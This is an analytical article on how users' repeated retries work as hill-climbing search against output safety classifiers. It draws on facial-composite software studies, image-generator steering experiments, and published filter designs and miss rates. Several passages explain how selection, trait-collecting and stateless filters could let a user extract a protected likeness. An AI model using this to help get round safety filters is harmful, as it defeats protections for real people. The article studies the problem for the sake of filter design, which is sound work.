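# Repeated user feedback as an optimizer against output safety classifiers

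## The feedback loop between a user and a safety filter

An output safety classifier, or filter, is a model that checks what a generative AI system produces and either allows or blocks it. Companies run filters behind chatbots and image generators to hold back material that the law or their own rules forbid, such as faked photographs of real people or instructions for making chemical weapons. Developers usually measure a filter by running it over a fixed set of test cases, but users change their requests based on what came back, try again, and keep whatever came closest to what they wanted. This loop amounts to a simple kind of optimization, and when the output has to pass through a filter, the user is also optimizing against the filter.

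### A service with one protected face

Suppose an image service must refuse to produce pictures that resemble a protected person. The user types a description, a generator draws a picture, and a filter compares the face in it with the protected person's face before the user sees anything.

Real services have taken on similar duties. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped users of its video app Sora 2 from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after King's daughter objected to demeaning clips. The company said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had already let public figures opt out of ChatGPT's image generation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. A Danish bill would put such protection for faces and voices into law, while still allowing satire, parody and political criticism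 unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026). Applying such exemptions requires judging what a picture is for, but the imaginary service has no exemptions and judges pictures by resemblance alone.

Face-recognition networks measure resemblance by converting each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 to 512 in the leading systems) arranged so that photographs of the same person give nearby lists. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a registry in which people enrol an embedding of their own face, so that others can check pictures against it without seeing the embedding. The image service can use the same comparison. Its filter computes the embedding of each new picture, measures its distance from the registered one,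 and blocks the picture if the distance is below a threshold.

The filter will make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless output that the filter blocks, in this case a picture of a stranger with a similar jaw. A false negative is a harmful output that it allows, such as a picture in which any friend would recognize the protected person. A stricter threshold allows fewer likenesses of the protected person but blocks more pictures of strangers.

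### One turn of the loop

A cycle starts with a request, which many services check before doing anything else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language-model check that refuses some requests before image generation starts. A second model then checks the text and images going into the generator. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it, and only this last check is output filtering.

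Each output the filter checks counts as one query. The filter allows or blocks the output, and the user sees either the picture or a notice. The round ends when the user decides what to try next. A round can include several queries, since one prompt can produce several pictures. In the logs analyzed in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), the commercial image generator Midjourney answered each prompt with a grid of four pictures.

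When the filter allows a picture, the user learns how close it came to the goal and that the filter lets a picture like it through. The user judges the closeness privately, and that judgement comes in degrees and can be detailed (right eyes, wrong chin). The filter's verdict, allowed or blocked, carries at most one bit of information. After a block, the user has only the verdict and can't tell whether the generator drew an excellent likeness or a stranger whom the filter mistook for the protected person. If the service words all its refusals alike, the user can't even tell whether a picture existed.

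Unlike the user, the system barely changes. The generator's weights stay fixed, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note about Midjourney, where only the human adapts. A typical filter also applies the same test to each new picture as it did to the last. The company may log both pictures, but the log has no effect until a person or another program reads it.

### Why keeping the better picture is a search

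Let *s(x)* be how close the user finds picture *x* to the goal, and *f(x)* the filter's verdict on it. The user keeps the best picture so far, *b*. A new picture *x* replaces *b* if *f(x)* is "allow" and *s(x)* > *s(b)*. Otherwise, the user keeps *b* and varies the request again. As long as the user's taste doesn't change, the score of the kept picture cannot fall.

Computer scientists call this procedure hill climbing. It is a form of black-box search, a family of optimization methods that use only a system's outputs, not its inner workings. A user can do it without knowing either term, as long as they have a preference and remember the best attempt so far. A witness needs roughly the same things to build a facial composite (a picture of a remembered face) by repeatedly picking the closest match from new sets of candidates.

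If the filter were perfect, a user who wanted the protected face would end up with one at the edge of what the filter permits, which would only faintly resemble the protected person. A real filter measures distances between embeddings, which sometimes don't match how similar the faces look to people. A picture that passes the filter even though the user scores it as a true likeness is a false negative, and the rule for keeping pictures retains any that turn up. The user doesn't have to know beforehand that such pictures exist, or why.

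Most users don't iterate much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted Midjourney prompts from early 2023 into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one image. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 645 threads (0.6%) reached ten. The longest had 77 prompts, or 308 images at four per prompt.

In threads of ten or more, though, the prompts steadily grew longer, used more stock phrases such as "highly detailed", and became more predictable to a language model. Prompts whose pictures users enlarged, which the researchers took as a sign of satisfaction, showed the same traits. The study found initial evidence that people were both adding details they had left out and adapting to the phrasing the model handles best. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) likewise found more editing within image sessions than in web search.

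It is less clear how much this editing helps. *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reconstructed 30,000 sessions from a public log and scored the images with automatic quality measures. Most users struggled to improve substantially on their first prompt. The scores measure general quality, not how close an image came to what the user had in mind, so they may understate users' progress, but the result is a reason not to assume that the average user is an efficient optimizer. These studies also examined ordinary image generation, not responses to a filter's verdicts, so applying their findings to safety filters is an inference.

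### Three kinds of user

Some users deliberately seek prohibited output. *Moderator* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants tried to get prohibited pictures out of moderated versions of the image model SDXL, without knowing the policy and for a bonus of one dollar. Of these participants, 65% failed within 15 attempts. The rest succeeded, but needed 8.3 times more attempts than with the original model. These numbers transfer poorly to a separate filter facing a determined user, because the experiment moderated the model itself and a one-dollar bonus gives people little reason to persist.

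Other users are blocked even though they asked for nothing forbidden. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) audited image models with 161 prompts, and at least one model moderated requests for a realistic portrait of a person with severe acne or a person covered with tattoos. The problem is common enough to have its own benchmark, *OVERT* (2025), built from harmless prompts that a model can mistake for harmful ones. In the imaginary service, this user might be a novelist who wants an invented face for a book cover and happens to describe one whose embedding is too close to the registered one.

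The novelist's obvious move is to reword and resubmit. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop interacting. Those conversations were emotionally and ethically sensitive, so people who want a book cover may well be calmer.

Some users drift towards the boundary without aiming for it. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes how image models can reproduce some real people's faces from their names but fabricate plausible strangers for unfamiliar names, and the user may not know which has happened. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows that prompts without names, for things as ordinary as a T-shirt, can also produce identifiable people, and warns that an uninformed user could mistake such a person for a synthetic one. Someone who starts from an invented face and picks the most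 lifelike version each round could plausibly drift towards a memorized one, though this is conjecture because neither paper follows a user over many rounds.

All three users put selection pressure on the filter. They receive only the pictures it allows, and every retry gives it another chance to allow one by mistake. Their intent affects which errors they encounter. The forger seeks false negatives, the drifter may stumble on one, and the novelist is mostly getting around a false positive, which harms nobody. But all three take the same steps, so a log of the novelist's fifteen retries may look a lot like the forger's.

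### How current filters are built

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two generations of a text filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. The researchers had a language model write requests and answers of both kinds, translated and paraphrased them for variety, and trained two classifiers on the result.

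One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once this estimate passes a threshold. On real traffic, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

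Judging requests and answers separately was a weakness, because some answers look harmless until one reads them next to the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges each answer in the context of the conversation. On its own, this classifier used 50% more computing than the pair. To reduce that, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and takes little computing, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The final score for that 5.5% gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing, and the user never notices it.

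In a month-long trial alongside live Claude traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query, justified or not. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's filters miss forbidden images. In a test using prompts designed to produce such images, 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The filter on finished images would have missed 87 of the 685, or 12.7%. Adding the check on prompts cut the misses to 27, or 3.9%. In the slower "thinking" mode, a smaller share of images broke the rules, but the combined checks missed 12.5% of those that did.

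The newer OpenAI card for Images 2.5 reports misses as a share of prompts rather than of unsafe images, which makes them look rarer. Adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture being shown 1.09% of the time for one of the two new models and 1.41% for the other. In the category closest to the protected face, a mixed one that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, the rates were 1.64% and 1.53%. The tests used a fixed list of prompts, with nobody looking at each picture and adjusting the next request.

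A filter's memory matters as much to the loop as its accuracy. A stateless classifier judges each query alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier queries. Anthropic's exchange classifier is partly stateful, because it reads the conversation so far, including any retries, but not the user's other conversations. Most published designs also use nothing beyond the current conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring one context at a time as the standard approach and presents an alternative for cyberattacks that people split across many accounts. Its monitor groups similar requests into clusters, which it uses to look up earlier requests related to each new one, and can judge them together.

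An image service with a stateless filter does not track a user's earlier attempts. If one user has already had thirty-nine near-likenesses of a protected person blocked, the fortieth gets the same scrutiny as the first.

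## How quickly witnesses evolve a face

Since the mid-2000s, police forces have used software that lets a witness build a facial composite by choosing among computer-generated faces. Computer scientists call this interactive evolution, because a person selects faces and the computer produces variations on them. The loop is much like the imaginary image service's, except that the witness mainly picks pictures instead of rewriting a request, and no filter checks the faces.

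These composite systems are probably the best-measured case of people searching for an image by selection. In ordinary image generation, only the user knows what they wanted, so the Midjourney logs can show how often people tried again but not how close they got. In a laboratory, researchers can show a volunteer a known face, ask the volunteer to recreate it, and count the rounds. They can then ask people who know the target to name the face in the result. *A decade of evolving composite techniques* pooled 6,464 of these answers from 23 studies of several kinds of composite. *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 30 police forces have used one such system, EvoFIT, in more than 8,500 investigations.

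### Sixty numbers for a face

To vary a face, a computer needs to describe it in numbers. *Interactive Evolutionary Generation of Facial Composites for Locating Suspects in Criminal Investigations* (2013) explains how EFIT-V, a system from the University of Kent that most British police forces came to use, does this. Solomon, Gibson and Mist started with 2,729 photographs of men and women from several ethnic groups. On each one they marked the outline of the face and its features with 190 points, which record the face's shape. Then they warped every photograph to the average shape, so that the features lined up, and recorded the colours of the pixels, which they call texture.

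The next step was principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which the items in a collection differ. The first component is the pattern that accounts for the most variation, the second accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. A witness would rarely have a word for what a component changes. For example, one of EFIT-V's shape components takes the head from long and pointed to square, and also thins the eyebrows and straightens the mouth.

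Leaving aside the separate handling of shape and texture, the model approximates any face as the average face plus a weighted sum of components:

face ≈ average face + *c*₁ × component 1 + *c*₂ × component 2 + … + *c*₆₀ × component 60

The weights *c*₁ to *c*₆₀ give the face's position in what researchers call face-space. Solomon and colleagues found by trial that 60 weights were enough for nearly photographic pictures. Each weight follows a bell curve across real faces, so the program can generate a plausible new face by drawing each weight at random from its curve.

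The image service's filter uses its embeddings only to compare faces, whereas EFIT-V can turn the numbers that represent a face back into a picture. A witness using EFIT-V is therefore searching for a set of 60 numbers but never sees the numbers themselves.

### One round of EFIT-V

The program begins with nine random faces. The witness can hide any obviously bad ones, then picks the one most like the offender. The program copies the chosen face's 60 numbers eight times and mutates the copies by changing some of their numbers at random. It then shows the eight new faces alongside the chosen one, unchanged, and the witness picks again.

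The mutation rule treats each of the 60 numbers separately. For number *i* in a copy, the program draws a random value *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and compares it with the mutation probability *p*:

*c*ᵢ′ = *c*ᵢ + *N*(0, 1) if *r*ᵢ < *p*

*c*ᵢ′ = *c*ᵢ if *r*ᵢ ≥ *p*

Here *N*(0, 1) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability *p* starts at 0.05, so on average three of the 60 numbers change in each copy. It falls by 0.001 every round, so the search takes smaller steps over time. According to *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* (2019), the faces in the tenth grid look far more alike than those in the first. The operator, usually a police officer, can raise or lower *p* if the witness finds the faces too similar or too different.

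The program always keeps the chosen face in the next grid, so the witness can pick it again if none of the new faces is better. This makes the search a form of hill climbing. Solomon and colleagues chose to keep the face partly because witnesses strongly need to see the likeness improve without setbacks. The program puts the surviving face in a random position so that the witness doesn't fix on one spot and neglect the rest.

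The Kent group decided to have witnesses pick one face from nine after trying two alternatives. In one, witnesses scored every face from 0 to 10, which took a long time and produced inconsistent scores. In the other, they chose between two faces at a time, which was easy but needed too many steps. An earlier Kent paper had described this trade-off between ease and speed. *Synthesis of Photographic Quality Facial Composites using Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Gibson, Pallares Bejarano and Solomon, reports simulations in which picking the best of a small group led to a near-perfect match in about 150 rounds, while choosing between pairs took about 350.

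Witnesses can also edit the face directly. They can use sliders to make the whole face older, heavier or friendlier, and other tools to widen a nose, keep a feature fixed from one round to the next, or add hair and wrinkles. Frowd (2021), in *Forensic Facial Composites*, notes that operators of the current version, EFIT-6, tend to select individual features first and evolve the face last. The figures below describe the older procedure.

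### Ideal witnesses and real ones

To tune the program, Solomon and colleagues replaced the witness with a simulation that knew the target's numbers and always picked the closest of the nine faces. A run ended when the chosen face came within a set distance of the target, called the recognition threshold. Across 1,000 randomly generated targets, this ideal witness needed just over 42 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so runs of 25 or 60 rounds were not unusual. Even a perfect chooser needs many rounds because one choice among nine faces conveys little information.

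The number of rounds also depends heavily on how close the match must be. The 150 rounds in the earlier simulations were needed to reach a near-perfect match, whereas the 42 were needed to reach an acceptable one. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the required closeness may not explain the whole gap.

Real witnesses usually finish in fewer rounds than the simulated ideal witness. After six years of feedback from police forces, Solomon and colleagues put the normal range at 2 to 25 rounds. Real witnesses had editing tools, which the simulation lacked, and stopped when the picture satisfied them, so the lower numbers don't show that people search better. The range is an impression from the field. The researchers thought that measuring a meaningful average would take too much human testing.

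Solomon and colleagues ran one controlled test with people, using colours instead of faces. They asked 24 volunteers to match a shade of orange and a shade of green by repeatedly choosing from nine swatches. A colour can be described with only three numbers, and the researchers used a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

The test compared three versions of the program. The basic version worked like EFIT-V. A second version also used the swatches that the volunteer rejected. It drew a boundary between the chosen colour and each rejected one, and for the next four rounds it was less likely to show colours on the rejected side. A third version let volunteers reject swatches but did not use the rejections.

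| Version | Rounds | Seconds | Final distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.8 | 149 | 3.19 |
| Learns from rejections | 17.9 | 169 | 3.29 |
| Ignores rejections | 22.8 | 181 | 3.38 |

The version that learned from rejections took about three fewer rounds than the basic version, but volunteers spent 20 seconds longer overall because marking the bad swatches took time. The matches were no closer. Volunteers felt more in control when they could reject swatches, even in the version that ignored their rejections. Solomon and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it provides little direct evidence about faces, but it shows that a search through only three dimensions can take a person about 20 rounds.

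### The Kent trials with remembered faces

The most useful counts for faces come from Mist, Gibson and Solomon (2015), in *Comparing Evolutionary Operators, Search Spaces, and Evolutionary Algorithms*. They wanted to know whether the design of the search matters when a real person makes the choices. Earlier developers had mostly used simulated users to settle such questions.

The researchers built a smaller face-space with 30 components from 90 photographs. In the first experiment, 32 people looked at 30 pairs of printed faces. Each pair showed the two extremes of one component, and the participants picked the 12 pairs whose faces differed most. Their choices largely matched the statistical ordering, with eight of the 12 components they favoured also among its first 12. The researchers used the 12 favoured components to make a reduced face-space for the later experiments.

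In the other three experiments, participants studied a target face for 10 seconds and then tried to recreate it from memory. Most runs used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds new candidates from pairs of chosen ones. Participants saw nine faces, marked the best, and could mark any others they thought were good. The program kept the best face unchanged and bred eight new ones from the marked faces. Participants continued until they thought no further improvement was possible. They then rated their composite out of 10, first from memory and again with the target beside it.

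The second experiment, with 15 people, compared ways of breeding. A new face either took each number at random from one of its two parents ("mixing") or averaged the parents' numbers. Mutation either added a random amount to a number or replaced it. The third experiment gave 21 people three face-spaces: all 30 components, the 12 that people had favoured, and the first 12 in the statistical ordering.

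The fourth, with 22 people, compared the genetic algorithm with differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. In each round, participants chose the better face in each of nine pairs. The table gives the average for each version.

| Version | Rounds | Seconds | Rating from memory | Rating beside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breeding methods (15 people)* | | | | |
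| Mixing, replacement | 10.6 | 195 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Averaging, replacement | 12.5 | 222 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Mixing, addition | 11.5 | 220 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Averaging, addition | 9.7 | 188 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| *Face-spaces (21 people)* | | | | |
| All 30 components | 10.7 | 205 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 chosen by people | 9.4 | 186 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| First 12 | 10.5 | 193 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| *Algorithms (22 people)* | | | | |
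| Genetic algorithm | 5.1 | 150 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Differential evolution | 5.3 | 161 | 6.6 | 4.7 |

Within each experiment, neither the breeding method, the algorithm nor the number of dimensions had a statistically significant effect on how long people took or how good they thought the result was. Mist and colleagues put this down to the imprecision of human face perception and to differences in how people used the program. They also concluded that simulated users may be a poor guide to design.

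Each experiment had about 20 people, and their results varied widely. For one breeding method, the average was 12.5 rounds, with a standard deviation of 8.6. A modest difference between designs could easily have gone unnoticed, so the results are stronger evidence against a large advantage for any one design than they are evidence that all the designs are equal.

The largest difference in the table is between experiments. The genetic algorithm in the fourth experiment used the same breeding method and 12 components as one version in each of the previous two experiments. People took 9.7 and 9.4 rounds with those versions, but only 5.1 in the fourth experiment. People in the fourth experiment spent longer on each round (about 30 seconds instead of 19 or 20) and rated their results at least as highly. The researchers didn't test this comparison, and the fourth experiment's participants were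 different people with more practice. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of rounds depends at least as much on the users' habits as on the algorithm.

The colour test supports the same conclusion. Its volunteers took roughly twice as many rounds to settle three numbers as most of these participants took to settle 12 or 30. This may be because small errors are easier to see in a plain colour than in a half-remembered face, so people keep correcting them for longer.

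### EvoFIT's bigger rounds

EvoFIT, developed by the universities of Stirling and Central Lancashire, needs fewer rounds than EFIT-V, but witnesses see more faces and make more choices in each. *(R)evolution in Crime-Fighting* (Aaen Stockdale, 2008) described a version that showed 18 faces at a time. The witness chose the six that looked most like the suspect, and the program bred 18 new faces from them, using about 50 components. Witnesses usually reached an acceptable likeness in about four rounds, after seeing up to 72 faces and making 24 choices. Four rounds of EFIT-V involve 33 faces and four choices.

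*Evolving the Face of a Criminal*, by Frowd, Bruce and colleagues, describes the full police procedure, which was larger still. A witness looked through 72 face shapes on four screens and picked about six, did the same with 72 textures, and then chose the best combination. Witnesses normally went through this three times, seeing as many as 432 images in a session of about an hour.

Showing witnesses more faces does not reliably improve their composites. Jackson (2023), in *Optimising EvoFIT by Reducing the Number of Faces Shown during Composite Construction*, argued that too many faces can overload a witness's memory. In one experiment, volunteers made composites using either one or two screens each for shape and texture. People who knew the targets correctly named 63.7% of the one-screen composites but only 43.3% of the two-screen ones. In another of Jackson's experiments, however, the full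 four screens gave the highest naming rate.

Jackson also asked 15 people who didn't know the targets to rate the likeness of the inner part of the face at each stage. On a scale of 1 to 7, random faces averaged 2.44. The average rose to 2.99 after the first round, 3.27 after the second, 3.43 after adjustments to the whole face, and 3.49 for the final image. About half the total gain came in the first round. Jackson's statistical tests favoured a straight line over a flattening curve, so the pattern of shrinking gains is only suggestive.

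A better starting point can help more than extra searching. Frowd and colleagues asked witnesses for three or four distinctive features of the target and built a face-space from photographs that matched those features. With this tailored space, the proportion of composites named correctly rose from 35.2% to 54.2%. The experiment used only six targets, but it makes sense that a thin face would be easier to find in a space with no wide ones.

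### From rounds to faces

A filter that judges each output separately has to judge every face, so the number of rounds understates how many judgments it makes. EFIT-V shows nine faces in the first round. Each later round shows eight new faces and the one carried over from the previous round, so the witness has seen 8*n* + 1 faces after *n* rounds.

Even this is a maximum, because mutation sometimes changes nothing. With *p* at 0.05, the chance that all 60 numbers stay the same is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. By the 42nd round *p* has fallen to about 0.01, and more than half of the copies should be identical to their parent. The last column below subtracts the expected number of duplicates, assuming that the operator doesn't adjust *p* and the software doesn't replace duplicates.

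| Rounds | Faces shown, at most | Expected distinct faces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 81 | 77 |
| 25 | 201 | 181 |
| 42 | 337 | 269 |

Participants in the Kent trials with the genetic algorithm also saw eight new faces a round, so their averages of about 5 to 12.5 rounds mean they saw roughly 40 to 100 faces. In most of those trials, they spent about 19 seconds on a round. At that pace, 42 rounds would take a little over 13 minutes.

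If an image service sent each of these faces through its filter, ten rounds would mean about 80 queries, and 42 rounds would mean more than 300. This is an inference, because the figures all come from searches in which every face reached the user. The number of queries per round also depends on the service, and ten rounds with Midjourney's grid of four produce only 40 pictures.

### How good the finished faces were

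Most of these searches ended well short of a perfect match. In the Kent trials, participants rated their composites at about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 10 from memory but only about 4 to 5 with the target in view. They had stopped because they could see no way to improve the picture, but they noticed errors they had missed when they compared it with the target. Someone who wanted a closer match would presumably need more rounds, or a better record of the target than a 10-second look.

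A face can get a low likeness rating and still be recognizable. In Jackson's comparison of one and two screens, people who didn't know the targets rated the finished composites about 4 out of 7 for likeness on average, but people who did know them named 55% of the composites correctly. For a service trying to protect somebody's likeness, recognition by friends and colleagues is the more relevant test.

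Police results look encouraging on that test. Solomon and colleagues cite West Yorkshire Police, who reported that EFIT-V composites led to correctly identifying the suspect in 55% of cases during one year spanning 2010 and 2011. The force conducted more than 400 interviews in that year. Laboratory rates for single composites are lower. In *An evaluation of post-production facial composite enhancement techniques*, Davis, Simmons and colleagues had eight people each make four EFIT-V composites of a soap-opera actor they didn't know. Viewers who could name the actor from a photograph correctly named 35.8% of the composites. Frowd cites a rate of 20% from another study.

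The police and laboratory figures measure different things. Many people may see a police appeal, which also gives them other clues, such as where and when the crime happened. The researchers also have interests in the systems they compare. Solomon and Gibson are directors of the company that sells EFIT-V, and Frowd helped develop its rival, EvoFIT.

The makers in the study by Davis and colleagues were poor judges of their own composites. Viewers correctly named only 30.6% of those the makers had ranked best, slightly below the rate for all the composites. Averaging each maker's four attempts into one picture raised the rate to 54.3%, probably because each attempt contained different mistakes. Combining several short searches may therefore produce a better result than a single search does.

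Mist and colleagues note that fatigue also limits how many faces people will look at and how finely they will grade them. Real cases are also harder than the Kent trials. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* reports that 80 people who used EFIT-V about two days after watching a staged theft took an average of 17.6 minutes to reach a likeness that satisfied them. Mist's participants, who began moments after seeing the target, took less than four minutes on average.

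Unlike a witness, a person misusing an image service could keep a photograph of the target on the screen instead of relying on memory, and could stop when tired and continue the next day. In one of the early Kent trials, an operator with the target in view reached an acceptable likeness after 27 rounds and about 20 minutes. Modern neural image generators also accept written descriptions, which may make the first picture much closer to the target than a random face.

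The filter would make the search harder for such a user. The composite programs always offered a full grid, including the faces closest to the target. A filter protecting that target would remove many of those faces as the search approached it, leaving the user to choose from the rest. The search might then take longer, produce a weaker likeness, or end when the user gave up. None of the composite studies tested this.

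## Steering modern generators by selection and written edits

The composite programs searched a space of faces that researchers had built by statistical analysis of photographs. Modern image generators learn much broader spaces, and people steer them mostly by typing. Both differences affect how many rounds a search takes, and therefore how many pictures a filter would have to classify.

### Searching a learned space

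A neural image generator turns a list of numbers, called latent variables, into a picture. The set of all possible lists is its latent space. After training, nearly every list produces a plausible picture of the kind of thing shown in the training images, and similar lists usually produce similar pictures. A person searching this space therefore spends few rounds on unusable pictures. EFIT-V's face-space has much the same advantage for faces, but a learned generator can provide it for any subject with enough example pictures.

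In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) made an early test of the idea with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained separate generators for shoes, faces and chairs, each with 20 latent variables.

The program showed 20 pictures a round. The user picked any number of them and set a slider for how much the next batch should vary. The program then bred new pictures by mixing the latent variables of two chosen parents, and added random noise to about half the results. It also included at least two completely new pictures each round to keep introducing new features.

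Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and then a face, with at least ten rounds for each. Many matched the shoe within a few rounds and saw nearly identical shoes in the rest. With faces, they usually captured only a few characteristics. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. The average search lasted 12.7 rounds, mostly because of the ten-round minimum.

The faces were probably still improving when the volunteers stopped. Afterwards, they chose their favourites from a shuffled set of everything they had selected. On average, the favourite face had appeared 79% of the way through the search, compared with 56% for the favourite shoe.

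The comparison somewhat favors shoes, because the target shoes came from the generator, so it could certainly produce them. Volunteers could choose any face, including their own, which the generator may not have been able to produce. The program also altered the pictures that users selected and sometimes lost the best one. Volunteers asked for a way to keep it, which EFIT-V provides.

More than half the volunteers collected traits, picking one picture for its hair and another for the shape of its face, then waiting for breeding to combine them. Someone searching for a protected face this way might select several pictures that don't individually resemble the protected person. A filter that compares each picture with the registered face would have little to block until late in the search. This is an inference, since the experiment had no filter.

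Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi (2020), in *CG-GAN*, added direct control of features. Their generator was trained on 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with features such as "beard". The researchers matched changes in the latent variables to these labels to find a direction in latent space for each feature. Users could breed faces as before, but could also press a button to move a face along one of these directions.

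Features tend to come bundled together. Reducing the beard, for example, also made a face look more feminine. To deal with this, users could lock a feature they wanted to keep. If *a* is the direction for the feature being changed and *b* is the locked direction, with length 1, the program moved the face along

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *b*)*b*

which is *a* with the part that points along *b* removed.

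Thirteen people made 16 composites of four target faces, in sessions of up to 30 minutes with the target in view. Seven viewers then tried to pick each composite's target from a line-up of five similar faces. For 10 of the 16 composites, at least half the viewers chose correctly, and the average success rate was 66%, compared with 20% for guessing. All four targets came from the generator, so this study too tested only faces it could produce. Better controls don't guarantee a short search. In a separate example, a user took 46 rounds and about 35 minutes to recreate a film actor's face.

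Searching a hand-built space can take even longer. Kruse and Connor (2016), in *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds*, represented computer-generated cities as grids of numbers for land, water, streets and buildings. Users saw nine cities a round and chose two as parents. Over 36 runs, they needed an average of 37 rounds and 18 minutes to satisfy a brief, even though a typical brief had only two or three requirements, such as water in view and tall buildings on the left. Of 900 pictures of cities generated purely at random, none met a specific brief.

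Cities and shoes are too different for the round counts to show how much time a learned generator saves. Kruse and Connor also reduced the user's rounds by adding a program that learned from the user's choices and made some of the selections itself. The search then ran for 52 rounds on average, but the user took part and saw pictures in only 18 of them.

### What written edits add

Suppose a user of the image service wants the face on the screen to look older, with a narrower jaw. If they can only select from random variations, they must wait for an older face, choose it, and repeat, and the older faces may have the wrong jaw. Typing "older, narrower jaw" specifies both changes at once and can produce a larger change than any of the variations.

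In practice, written edits help less than one might expect. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separated two reasons why a user might not get the picture they want:

shortfall = (best possible picture − best the generator can make) + (best the generator can make − what the user gets)

Each term is a score for how well a picture meets the user's goal. To isolate the second gap, the researchers had 277 people use a model to try to reproduce pictures it had made, with five prompts per picture. Across ten models, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, other people judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They rated 60% of attempts unsatisfactory.

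Some of the improvement came from having more tries. The researchers gave a language model each person's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts as people had, the best variation achieved 52% of their improvement. With 20 variations, the best achieved 87%. This matters for filters because even a user who learns little from each result may get closer to a goal by generating more pictures and keeping the best.

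Vafa and colleagues then compared written edits with selection, using 500 new participants and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Everyone began with a written prompt. One group kept rewriting it, while the others chose between their current picture and two variations. Some selectors saw random variations. For others, a program trained on simulated users set the size of the changes at each stage. The table gives the results for ordinary images after five attempts, scored by automatically measured similarity to the target.

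| Method | Last picture closer than first | Average gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Written edits | 54.7% | 0.025 |
| Selection, random variations | 62.0% | 0.040 |
| Selection, learned variations | 74.2% | 0.053 |

Selection did better, but the measure favoured it. A selector could always keep the current picture, whereas the last written attempt counted even if an earlier one was closer. A real user would keep the earlier one. Newer models may also follow written instructions better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that writing instructions always works better than selecting images, and it suggests that users could write instructions to get close to the picture they want, then refine it by selection.

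Smaller studies had similar results. In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023), eight people used each method for 20 rounds, and six preferred the picture they got by selection. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) reports that text worked less well for changing one part of an image and often led to repeated trial and error. Participants did better when they could draw on the picture to show what they meant.

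People learn to write prompts for a particular model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at copying a target image. Those using DALL-E 3 got closer than those using the older DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only about half the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model by trial and error within a single session.

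Text generators may be just as hard to steer. Vafa and colleagues asked 62 people to get a language model to rewrite a headline to match a target version, without using the target's words. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time. The ban on copying makes the test artificial, but people refining an answer often know what they want without having the words for it.

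### Rounds to satisfaction in recent studies

A few recent studies counted how many rounds people took to get a picture they liked. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025), people adjusted a landscape image to a theme such as "warm" by choosing from 25 versions each round, which differed in 12 settings such as brightness and contrast. The program used each person's choices to build a statistical model of their taste, then used the model to pick the next versions.

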